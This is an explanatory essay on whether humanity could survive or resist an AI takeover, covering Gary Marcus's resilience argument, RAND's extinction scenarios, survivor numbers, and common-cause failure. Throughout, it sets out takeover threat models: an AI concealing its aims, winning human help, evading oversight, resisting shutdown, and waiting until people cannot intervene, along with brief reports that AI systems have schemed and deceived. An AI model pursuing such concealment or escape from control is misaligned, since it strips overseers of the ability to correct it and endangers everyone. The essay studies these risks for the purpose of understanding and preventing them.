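# Could humanity resist an AI takeover, or are controlled and degraded societies the likelier danger?

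## What is the argument from human resilience, and what outcomes does it concern?

The argument from human resilience is that artificial intelligence is very unlikely to kill everyone, because people are too numerous, too far apart and too different from one another for any single cause to reach them all. Few people who make this argument think AI is harmless. Many expect it to contribute to wars, epidemics or new forms of tyranny, but doubt that it would leave no survivors. If they are right, the worst realistic outcomes are that some people use AI to entrench themselves in power, or that societies gradually lose the ability to run their own affairs.

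### Gary Marcus's version

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since at least 2023 that AI might kill a great many people but is very unlikely to kill everyone, because humans are genetically diverse, spread across the globe and resourceful. His 2023 essay *p(doom)* takes its title from half-joking Silicon Valley slang for the probability a person assigns to AI causing a catastrophe. Marcus used the term more strictly, for the chance that everyone dies within the next hundred years or so. He distinguished it from p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills at least 1% of the population, which today is more than 80 million people.

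Marcus thought extinction very unlikely and catastrophe much more likely. Covid-19 killed about one person in a thousand. A nuclear war would kill far more and set civilisation back, but some people would probably survive, and extinction means killing people "in every nook and cranny on earth". A catastrophe would require much less. In one of his examples, criminals who have bet against the stock market use AI to shut down the American power grid and internet, the US government wrongly blames Russia, and the two countries go to war.

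The argument rests on people being hard to reach and on nobody having described a convincing way to reach them. Marcus relied on the second ground in an interview that year, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023), where he said extinction did not much concern him, "at least for now", because the scenarios were "not that concrete". This ground is much weaker than the first, as he more or less concedes in the essay. Sceptics once could not imagine heavier-than-air flight or nuclear weapons either, and being unable to estimate a danger does not protect people from it.

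In May 2025 Marcus still considered outright doom "vanishingly unlikely", but by July he put its probability at about 3%. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he attributed the increase largely to the release that month of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. For days the model produced antisemitic and sexually violent text that the company could not stop. Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Marcus now took seriously the possibility that a reckless person with worldwide reach, a devoted following and leverage over governments could spread a poorly controlled AI, not necessarily a very clever one, through robots and military systems.

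None of this touches the premises about human resilience, which Marcus repeats in the same essay. What moved was his estimate of how likely somebody is to let a dangerous system loose. But the two can't stay wholly apart. The chance of extinction by this route is the chance that the scenario happens, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. If the scenario has a one-in-five chance and accounts for the whole 3%, then it kills everyone 15% of the time, which is a long way from vanishing. (Marcus may not have meant the figure so strictly. The essay opens with literal extinction and closes with "significant harm to the world", a far milder thing.)

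The dispute returned to the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed, giving a personal estimate above 10% within ten years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that such people underestimate humanity. Their worry is mostly about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work. Marcus wrote that even if superintelligence existed and were trying to take over, somebody would still have to explain how motive and intelligence together would lead to the death of the whole species, and that he had never seen anyone from that camp do it well. He also called the concentration of power in the leading AI companies highly dangerous in itself.

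The usual explanation for why an AI would attempt a takeover is *misalignment*, meaning that it pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. Grok's outbursts were a minor, crude example. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to object that an AI would need to have wants before it could want everyone dead. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now counts his earlier objections among those that come to mind first and have well-known rejoinders. One rejoinder is that an AI could compete with people for control without being hostile to them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that a system working towards some quite different goal may do better with more resources and fewer interruptions, and so may come into such competition. They don't claim that every capable AI must behave like this.

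### What people mean by doom

Much of the disagreement over p(doom) is about what the term means. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use it for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Published estimates that differ enormously may therefore not answer the same question. *X-risk*, short for existential risk, is also ambiguous. Gowers uses it only for extinction by AI, while philosophers have long used it more broadly. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes the phrase "similarly bad outcomes" from the AI researcher Samuel Marks and asks what could be similarly bad, which is a fair question with several answers.

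The mildest outcome is a *recoverable catastrophe*, a disaster after which people can rebuild. Even then, billions might die, recovery might take centuries, and the new institutions might look nothing like the old ones. People could also recover from the collapse but permanently lose power, for example if they restored their cities while AI systems kept making every major decision.

*Extinction* means the death of every human being, so humanity is not yet extinct while a few people survive, even if they can no longer have children. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the ending of *AI 2027*, a much-discussed 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which biological weapons kill most people within hours and drones then hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines. Without the drones, humanity would avoid extinction, but the submarine crews would still return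 to a planet run by AI.

In an *irreversible collapse*, people live on but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. Imagine scattered farming villages with no fuel, no machinery and no books to start again from. Geographic spread would have saved the species there, and not much else. (Permanence is hard to establish, of course. A failure to recover by some particular date shows only that recovery is slow.)

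*Permanent disempowerment* means that people survive but permanently lose any real influence over the course of civilisation. They may still be numerous and quite comfortable. This could happen through an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world's future against the will of most people, whether or not anybody is killed. It could also happen without a struggle, war, plague or collapse, if ministries and firms hand decisions to software because it makes better ones. Each handover is sensible on its own, but in the end officials approve decisions that they can neither check nor undo.

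In a *controlled society*, a small group of people holds power through AI and nobody can realistically remove them. An example is a junta whose soldiers and police are machines, so it need not fear a mutiny. The population is alive, the economy works, and humans are still in charge. Solving misalignment would not prevent this outcome, because the junta depends on machines that do exactly what their owners intend.

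In a *degraded society*, people have lost much of their skill, knowledge, bargaining power or ability to correct mistakes, though nobody has seized control. Marcus's 2023 essay gives a small example, in which the rich hire human tutors and the poor get cheap AI tutors that give false information. He concludes that a catastrophe need not involve mass death. Citizens who can't tell when the software is wrong would also be poorly prepared to stop a dictator from taking over.

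Older classifications cover some of these outcomes. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a disaster existential if it either wiped out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduced its potential. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what they lock in. *Lock-in* is a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse, possibly for centuries. Extinction locks in a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse locks in a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia locks in a civilisation with little or no value.

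Ord also divides dystopias by who wants them, according to a reference page on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. Some of the people living in an enforced dystopia want it, nobody wants an undesired one, and most people want a desired one. A permanent controlled society would usually be an enforced dystopia, and the page's examples are Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and, arguably, North Korea. A permanently degraded society could be an undesired dystopia, or a desired one if people like the convenience. A forty-year dictatorship ruins millions of lives, but it is not an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense because it is not permanent.

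Sienicki and Sienicki consider three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. Disempowerment differs from Ord's dystopia because it depends on humanity's influence over the future, whatever the quality of life. If twelve people ruled the world through AI, they would still have that influence, but it is unclear whether humanity would. Whether a controlled society counts as disempowerment depends on how widely people must share influence before humanity as a whole has it, which the paper does not settle.

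The overlaps also mean that the probabilities of the three endpoints can't simply be added. Suppose extinction, collapse and disempowerment each have a 10% chance. On the definitions above, extinction excludes the other two, since both need survivors, but collapse and disempowerment can happen to the same people. The chance of at least one endpoint is then between 20%, if collapse and disempowerment always coincide, and 30%, if they never do. If a resilience argument ruled out extinction, a risk of 10% to 20% would remain, and probably more, because in some futures where everyone would have died, people would instead survive without power. Sienicki and Sienicki accordingly warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint as if they were independent.

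### Surviving, resisting and recovering

*Resilience*, like *doom*, is a vague word. It can mean the ability to survive a shock, to resist an opponent or to recover afterwards, and good evidence of one ability may not be evidence of another.

Biological evidence is most useful on the question of survival. An article in The Conversation explains that species with wide ranges come through catastrophes better. It contrasts pandas and polar bears, which have small ranges and are endangered, with red foxes and brown bears, which are not endangered, and notes that humans have the largest range of any mammal. A RAND Corporation team that studied AI and extinction started from a similar hypothesis, as one of its members wrote in Scientific American. Survival in this sense requires only that a group large enough to reproduce escapes harm. But the evidence comes from asteroid impacts and other natural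 shocks, which do not seek out survivors, as a hostile AI could.

To resist an AI system, or a junta that uses one, people have to notice what is happening, agree on a response and still control something that matters, such as the electricity supply. Living on six continents doesn't help with any of that and could easily make agreement harder. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, treats whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as an open question, separate from how hard alignment is. But Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports widespread agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, and much less agreement that extinction would follow. Those advocates could accept Marcus's whole argument about how widely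 people are spread and still expect a superintelligence to take over.

Recovery takes knowledge, tools, cooperation and time. Sienicki and Sienicki note that two disasters with the same death toll can lead to very different futures if only one permanently destroys the means of reconstruction. Slow breeding also hinders recovery, since any large mammal takes a long time to rebuild its numbers after a crash. Recovery also requires that nobody can prevent it, so a population that has failed to resist may never get the chance.

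Of Marcus's reasons, genetic and geographic diversity bear mainly on survival. The case for resistance and recovery depends mostly on resourcefulness, which AI could erode. People in a degraded society have, by definition, lost much of their skill or their capacity to correct mistakes, so saying that people are good at correcting mistakes does not answer that danger.

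## Could an AI kill everyone, when people are so many and so scattered?

In May 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a direct test of the survival argument. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Their reasons for it were much the same as Marcus's, and they tried to disprove it by describing such a scenario.

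Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explained the approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team did not ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. Nor did they count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as a positive result, however terrible. This keeps the awkward question of motive out of the way, since an AI that can't kill everyone is no extinction threat whatever its goals. (It also means that the study yields no probability. Vermeer was sceptical that the probabilities other people had produced were much use to policymakers.)

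However, while one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, this test can't confirm it, because somebody might always think of a scenario that hasn't been examined. The word "conclusively" also sets a high standard, so a scenario that would probably kill everyone but has a couple of doubtful steps doesn't refute the hypothesis.

### Nuclear weapons, disease and the climate

Vermeer and his co-authors think some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads that nine countries hold. There are too few warheads to target everybody or to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

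According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), they also concluded that an AI could not "at present" cause a nuclear war, because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if governments put AI models into the decision chain or if an AI gained unauthorised access. A single bad procurement decision could therefore invalidate this conclusion, whereas the finding about survivors should hold unless someone builds many more warheads.

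The RAND researchers worried more about disease. Vermeer wrote that engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they infected, and that AI could help to spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that communities that saw such a plague coming would isolate themselves, and something would then have to reach them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reproduces the report's more guarded conclusion that the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. According to ABC News, the researchers still imagined people, rather than an autonomous AI, running such an attack. That fits what AI companies encounter now. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked attempts by people to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

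The authors dismissed ordinary warming as an extinction threat because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a mass of these gases smaller than that of the plastic people produce each year would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. Being scattered would not protect people, because they all share one atmosphere.

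The Sociable quotes the report as calling the climate scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The falsification was only potential because the authors had found a way to kill everyone but could not see how AI would be instrumental in it. Their hypothesis narrowly survived as a claim about AI, but the scenario refuted the broader idea that people are too scattered for anything to reach them all.

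### How few survivors are enough?

To illustrate how hard it would be for a disease to kill everyone, Vermeer imagined a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people. Of the slightly more than 8 billion people alive today, just over 800,000 would survive.

Even that assumes the disease reaches everyone. If it reaches a share *r* of the population and kills a share *k* of those it reaches, the number of survivors is 8 billion × (1 − *r* × *k*). If *k* is still 99.99% but one person in ten escapes infection, about 801 million people survive, roughly a thousand times as many as if everyone were infected. Making the disease deadlier would hardly change that number. This is why the isolated communities matter so much to RAND's conclusion.

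Vermeer thought a few thousand people would be enough to revive the species, far fewer than 800,000. Biologists call the smallest group with a good chance of lasting for a stated period a *minimum viable population*. Published estimates for humans differ enormously, partly because researchers were answering different questions.

The 50/500 rule, a rule of thumb in conservation, covers only genetics. It is based on the *effective* population, which is roughly the number of individuals who, breeding under ideal conditions, would preserve as much genetic diversity as the real population does. This number is usually far smaller than the headcount. An effective population of 50 avoids serious inbreeding in the short term, and one of 500 keeps enough variety for later generations to adapt. The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth* applies the rule to people after an apocalypse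 and estimates that 250 to 500 survivors would meet the short-term goal and 2,500 to 5,000 would meet the long-term one.

Other estimates for animals account for chance events as well as genetic problems, and they are higher. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an earlier analysis of 102 vertebrate populations, which found a median minimum viable population of 5,816 adults and a mean of 7,316. American Scientist's *A Magic Number?* reports a proposed target of about 5,000 adults for threatened species, though conservation biologists dispute whether any one number suits all species. That target was meant to let a species live out a normal evolutionary span of one to ten million years, and people recovering from a catastrophe would have a more modest goal, at least at first.

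The lowest estimates of how many people could sustain a population come from studies of interstellar travel. Marin and Beluffi's *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel* (2018) simulated a voyage lasting many generations and found that a crew of 98 could be enough. They compared this with Moore's estimate of 150 to 180 and Smith's of 14,000 to 44,000. A table of such studies in *World ships* (2020) covers the same range. But 98 is a floor, and it depends on a breeding scheme designed to minimise inbreeding, which survivors of a plague are unlikely to follow. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* notes that the genetic studies don't consider whether so few people could do all the necessary work. Survivors on Earth would not have to produce their own air, but they would still have to grow food.

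| Share of people killed | Survivors, out of 8 billion | Estimates that this number satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 800,000 | All of them |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | All of them |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | Those up to about 5,000 adults, but not Smith's |
| 99.99999% | 800 | The short-term genetic rule, Moore's, and Marin and Beluffi's |
| 99.999999% | 80 | None |

The survivors' prospects would be worse than the table suggests, because it counts them as if they all lived in the same place. If 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land, there would be about one person per 190 square kilometres.

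Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation, worked through the same case of 800,000 survivors and added wrecked infrastructure and a temporarily colder climate. She judged extinction "fairly unlikely". She roughly calculated that groups would either be large enough already or could find one another by crossing distances comparable to the size of England or Wales. Leftover food would give them time to learn to farm and fish. Between one and two billion people now live by subsistence farming, so many of the survivors would already know how to farm.

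Rodriguez estimates the genetic minimum at only 100 to 1,000 people. Yet she thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, because failed harvests and natural disasters would threaten them long before inbreeding did. She gives weight to the record of explorers who died in places where other people lived well, such as the more than one hundred members of the Franklin expedition who died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Her calculation also has a weakness that matters for disease in particular, because survivors who fear infection may avoid strangers, which would protect them from the pathogen but keep them from finding enough other people to recover.

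Her survivors face weather, hunger and one another, but no enemy that goes looking for them.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer and his co-authors concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the relevant physical systems, could win people's help and hide its actions for long enough, and could keep operating once nobody was left to maintain it. Vermeer thought it plausible that somebody would create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally.

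Axios reported in September 2026 that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, had found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods on its own, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But existing systems are much closer to meeting some of RAND's four requirements than others.

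One requirement is that the AI has the objective of killing everyone. Experts generally agree, according to Axios, that Claude, Grok and ChatGPT are not plotting to end the world. This is reassuring about those models' present behaviour, but a person could supply the objective. A nihilistic cult, for example, could give it to a capable model even if that model wasn't misaligned. Current systems lack the ability to carry such a goal through a long and complicated plan.

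Of the abilities an AI would need to kill everyone, persuasion and concealment are probably the closest to existing. Vermeer noted in 2025 that developers had already observed that AI could scheme and deceive, and Axios mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. An AI could sometimes avoid lying by paying people for work without telling them its purpose. Still, misleading the person who set a task is much easier than hiding an industrial programme from foreign governments until it is too late to stop it.

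An AI's control of physical systems depends partly on what people connect to it. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) count millions of robots already in use, including self-driving vehicles and drones, and warn that an attacker could attack many of them at once through a shared flaw. They think a generally capable robot is plausible in the near future, though many problems remain to be solved. Their worst scenarios fall far short of extinction. One, a coordinated attack on two neighbouring American ports and the fuel stored around them, would endanger about a million people.

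The ability to run without people is the furthest away. Data centres need electricity, replacement parts and repairs, all of which currently depend on human workers, so an AI that killed those workers today would soon stop running. The Sociable quotes the RAND report's conclusion that, if enough people died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

This is a good reason to doubt that extinction will come soon, but a weaker reason to doubt it later, since an AI capable of the rest of the plan would presumably notice the problem and wait. Meanwhile, companies are trying to build general-purpose robots for ordinary commercial reasons, such as labour shortages. Vermeer and colleagues observe that if robots take over many repair jobs, few trained people may be available to restore services after an attack. Buying these robots would therefore give an AI a maintenance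 workforce while shrinking humanity's own.

The four requirements also probably do not all apply to every scenario. For disease they plausibly do, because somebody or something must go after the isolated communities. But according to The Sociable, the report lists only three for the climate scenario: organising the manufacturing, hiding it, and having the objective of extinction. It leaves out survival without human maintainers, presumably because gases that persist for centuries would keep heating the planet after the machines had stopped.

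### Why pursue the last survivors?

Forecasters who doubt that AI will cause extinction often point to the logistics. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that counted any fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, several teams argued that even this would take an enormous effort. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who need nothing from the wider world. Killing them would require finding them, along with islanders and forest villagers, and the teams argued that an AI would have no reason to bother because these people could do so little to obstruct it. One team compared them to raccoons, which humans haven't tried to exterminate because raccoons don't threaten them.

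The argument starts from an AI that wants to stop people from switching it off. The people who could do that mostly live near power stations, data centres and military bases. Once the AI has killed them, each further group is harder to reach and less of a threat, so an AI that weighs effort against benefit should stop well before the last village. To kill everyone, it would have to value doing so for its own sake.

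That argument is persuasive for an AI that has limited means and sees people as opponents. But an AI with the world's industry at its disposal might easily spare the resources for even a huge search, and it would have at least a small reason to search, because the villagers' descendants might one day build a rival AI. And although nobody has tried to exterminate raccoons, people have driven many other species extinct without trying to.

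Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of extinction in mind. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on their book's website, they write that the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI is that it consumes the Earth's resources for some goal and wipes out humanity in the process. The AI would not need to hunt people down. If machines covered the land with factories, or altered the climate to suit themselves, communities in New Guinea and New Jersey would die for the same reason. One tournament team similarly suggested that machines might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, without regard for anyone living on it.

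Vermeer seems to contradict this. He wrote that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, and the report made intent a condition of extinction in all three. But according to the passages in The Sociable, the climate scenario needed intent because production on that scale would have to be hidden from human observers. Secrecy matters only while those observers can still intervene. Once they can't, an AI could change the atmosphere openly, as a by-product of something else, and the argument that it must be aiming at extinction no longer holds. So RAND's claim about intent holds while people are still in control, and Yudkowsky and Soares are describing what happens after that.

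Their argument also rests on demanding premises. The AI must already be unstoppable, it must want the resources of every habitable place, and it must not care even slightly whether people live. The last premise is especially disputable, because a power with a whole planet's industry would give up very little by setting aside a reserve for humans, and even a faint preference for their survival might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares treat survival as a niche possibility and compare it to a miracle cure that leaves a poisoned man paralysed. The comparison conveys their confidence but gives others little reason to share it.

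It is also unclear how to test the idea. *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* (2024) examines the argument that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction, and sets out properties that a model must have to provide any information about that argument. If the models simple enough to analyse lack those properties, whether people survive in a simulation isn't evidence for or against the argument. Extinction as a side effect is a coherent possibility that the logistical argument doesn't refute, but there is little evidence for it beyond the reasoning itself.

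### The limits of the RAND study

In their RAND study, Vermeer and his co-authors examined three means of destruction that people already understand. An AI far more capable than any human scientist might find others, but nobody can assess a weapon without a description of it. Jacob Coxon, whose warning revived the debate in September 2026, conceded that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". ABC News also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissing such arguments as science fiction. It is reasonable for Guerrero-Saade to ask for a mechanism. But the failure to name a fourth means of destruction is better evidence about AI that works with known tools than about superintelligence, which is supposed to be dangerous mainly because it could invent new ones.

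The study also took its three means mostly one at a time. Its authors acknowledged that a capable adversary would realistically combine them, and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. The effect can be large. If a plague leaves 800,000 people and a later disaster kills 99% of those, 8,000 remain, which is at the dangerous end of Rodriguez's range. (That may overstate the danger, since a place remote enough to escape the plague may well escape the next disaster too.)

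Within these limits, the study shows that using all the world's nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, and neither would ordinary climate change. A plague might, but only if something also reached the people who had shut themselves away. Anyone who predicts extinction by known means must therefore explain how the last few hundred thousand survivors would die, and an AI starting a nuclear war doesn't explain that. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that any extinction argument must explain why intervention, biological survival and adaptation would all fail. Vermeer recommends precautions that would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. He also recommends research on AI safety, but opposes shutting AI development down because people care a great deal about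 its benefits.

The most serious omission is time. RAND's isolated communities escape a plague, but how long they remain safe afterwards depends on who controls the rest of the planet. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that avoiding extinction for a fixed period is different from avoiding it indefinitely. Even if a hostile AI only halved the number of survivors every ten years, after allowing for births, 800,000 people would become fewer than 800 after a century. An AI that had first won control, which might not require killing many people, would have no deadline.

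## How does diversity protect a population, and when does it fail?

Diversity protects a population when its members respond differently to the same event, so that some survive what ruins others. Marcus relies on this when he cites humanity's genetic and geographic diversity, as did the RAND team when it expected isolated communities to outlast a plague. But the protection lasts only while members' failures have separate causes, which may not be true even of a large, scattered and varied population.

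### The insurance effect

Ecologists call this protection the *insurance effect*. Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau set out the theory in 1999 for ecosystems whose conditions change over time. Suppose a meadow contains one grass that thrives in wet years and another that thrives in dry ones. In most years at least one of them does well, so the meadow's total growth varies less than it would with either grass alone. Variety can also raise average growth, because a meadow with many species is more likely to include one that suits the weather. *Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance* reports an experiment on bacteria in a fluctuating environment, in which more diverse communities were more productive on average and their production fluctuated less.

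The benefit depends on how much the species rise and fall together. If *n* species each have a growth variance of σ², and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average growth is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]. With no correlation, a thousand species reduce the variance to a thousandth of a single species' variance. With a correlation of 0.3, they reduce it only to about 30%, and adding another thousand species makes almost no difference.

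A population therefore needs members that respond differently to change, as well as many that can do the same job. *The illusion of functional stability* distinguishes these two properties in microbes. Redundancy means that many microbes carry genes for the same function, and insurance means that they also respond differently when conditions change. Similarly, a hospital with three backup generators has redundancy, but it has very little insurance if one flooded diesel tank would stop all three.

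The theory is also about the output of the whole ecosystem. A meadow can stay green through a drought that kills most of its original plants, and humanity could likewise survive a catastrophe that killed most people.

### What each kind of diversity protects against

Genetic diversity helps mainly against disease. *A systematic review of ecological attributes that confer resilience to climate change* notes, in the context of restoring ecosystems, that genetic diversity widens the range of responses among populations. People's responses vary too. For instance, carrying one copy of the sickle-cell gene gives considerable protection against severe malaria. But genetic diversity hardly helps against economic or military defeat. No one's genes protect them from bombs, and a power grid failure affects everyone connected to the grid. Genetic diversity also helps little against threats to which all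 human bodies are vulnerable, such as extreme heat.

Geographic diversity guards against disasters with a limited reach, including earthquakes, regional famines and most wars. It also helps against a plague if people stop travelling in time. It doesn't help against a change in the atmosphere, as in RAND's climate scenario, and it does little against a computer attack that can cross an ocean in a second. Even a remote island is vulnerable to a failure of world shipping if it imports all its fuel.

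Institutional diversity protects against bad decisions and capture. Countries with different governments, courts and newspapers tend to make different mistakes, and if a coup succeeds in one, its neighbours can still shelter the exiles. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes this diversity as civilisation's insurance, because many peoples and institutions fail for unrelated reasons. The paper adds that institutions can lose this protection by growing alike, and cites research that traced the fragility of financial networks to such similarity.

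Technological diversity protects against a flaw in any one tool. Paper records let a hospital keep treating patients when its software fails, and a hand pump works without electricity. This kind of diversity is probably the easiest to lose, because each organisation saves money by adopting standard equipment.

These protections are poor substitutes for one another. If everyone's water supply runs on the same control software, genetic diversity does not protect them from a flaw in it. Marcus's evidence about genes and geography is therefore good evidence about some threats but almost irrelevant to others.

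### Common-cause failure

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause defeats many supposedly separate safeguards or communities at once. Chin and colleagues mention the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which began with such a failure. The aircraft had several airspeed sensors, but the same ice crystals obstructed them all and left the crew with unreliable readings.

The effect on a population is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose *n* communities face a catastrophe, and a shared cause defeats all of them with probability *c*. If there is no shared cause, which has probability 1 − *c*, each community fails with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that two fail is then *q* × *q*, and the chance that all *n* fail is *q*ⁿ. Adding the two ways in which everyone can fail gives:

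P(all fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

A very severe catastrophe might give each of 1,000 communities a 99% chance of failing. If *c* is zero, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. If *c* is 0.01, the chance is about 0.01, more than two hundred times as high. Adding communities would hardly reduce it, because it can't fall below *c*. Separate failures would contribute more than the shared cause only if *c* were below roughly one in 23,000.

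In the model, the number of communities can also make a population look safer than it is, even when no single threat affects them all. If the 1,000 communities form ten blocs, and each bloc depends on one supplier whose failure ruins every community in it, the population has only ten separate chances of survival.

| Groups that fail separately, each with a 99% chance of failing | Chance that all fail if *c* = 0 | Chance that all fail if *c* = 0.01 |
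|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The 1% figure is only an illustration. Someone who believes in human resilience can argue that *c* is much smaller for most catastrophes, and RAND's difficulty in finding a convincing example gives that some support. But the argument has to be about *c*, because the number of people, countries or islands doesn't settle the question.

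Uncertainty about *c* matters too. Suppose someone is 90% sure that no shared cause could defeat everyone, but thinks that if one exists, it has a 10% chance of doing so. Their overall value for *c* is 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.01 again. Only someone extremely confident that nobody has overlooked anything would get the tiny probability in the first row of the table.

### An opponent that learns

Unlike a random shock, a deliberate attacker can look for a weakness. Chin and colleagues describe a guard who passes an entrance every three minutes, leaving an intruder about two and a half minutes to force it. A fire that started there at random would burn for at most three minutes before the guard saw it, but an intruder who has watched the guard's rounds can pick the right moment every time.

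An opponent gains a great deal from a second attempt, even if it learns nothing from the first. Among the 1,000 communities with no shared cause of failure, one attack leaves ten survivors on average, and the chance that it leaves none is 0.00004. If the opponent can then attack the survivors at the same odds, each community has a one-in-10,000 chance of surviving both attacks. The chance that none survives rises to about 0.90 (0.9999 to the power of 1,000).

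That calculation assumes people survived the first attack by chance. If they survived because they lived on islands the weapon couldn't reach, repeating the attack would achieve nothing, and the opponent would need to learn how to reach islands.

Learning can also raise *c*, since an opponent can search for a shared weakness. If each attack has an independent 1% chance of defeating everyone, 70 attacks give the opponent slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. But defenders also learn from failed attacks. If they can identify and disarm the opponent after its first failure, it can't make the other 69 attempts.

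The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) analyses defence as a game. An attacker chooses a row of the table below, and a defender who has seen that choice then chooses a column. The defender wants the result to be *a*.

| Attacker's choice | Defender plays α | Defender plays β | Defender plays γ |
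|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With three possible responses, the defender can always get *a* by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, the defender loses whenever the attacker chooses 3. More generally, if no result appears twice in a column, a defender with *R* responses to *D* attacks cannot keep the number of different results below *D*/*R*. This is the *law of requisite variety*, by which a defender needs enough different responses to match the different things that can go wrong. An attacker that invents new moves adds rows to the table, which raises this limit if the defender's set of responses is fixed.

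People often state the law too strongly. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version with an extra term:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V measures variety on a logarithmic scale, D is the disturbances, R is the responses, and E is the conditions the defender is trying to keep stable. K is whatever passive protection absorbs without a response. The page's example is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment of food and poisons, even though it can only increase or decrease its random movements.

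Ashby's examples were a tortoise, whose shell blocks bites and blows of every kind, and a fencer without armour, who has to see each thrust coming and parry it. Humanity's geographic spread works mostly like the shell. It can save people from a plague they can't treat, because the plague doesn't reach them. Resisting an opponent that changes its methods is more like fencing. It takes information, time and a suitable response, and being scattered provides none of them.

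Even a large range of possible responses may not be enough, because a system can often do more than it will do, as Chin and colleagues point out. They describe an army that has plenty of troops, but in the wrong places, and the enemy attacks before the troops can move.

Still, diversity sometimes hinders a deliberate opponent. *The portfolio effect cushions mosquito populations and malaria transmission* applies the same reasoning to mosquito control, where the insects' diversity makes them harder to suppress. This precedent is encouraging, but people take decades to replace losses that mosquitoes replace in weeks, and no one has put a whole civilisation's resources into exterminating mosquitoes.

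### Is AI reducing the variety that people rely on?

If AI is eroding the protection that diversity gives, it is mainly doing so by making institutions and technology more alike, since using a chatbot doesn't reduce people's genetic variety or move them physically closer together. Variety in institutions and technology matters more for resisting an opponent than for surviving a plague.

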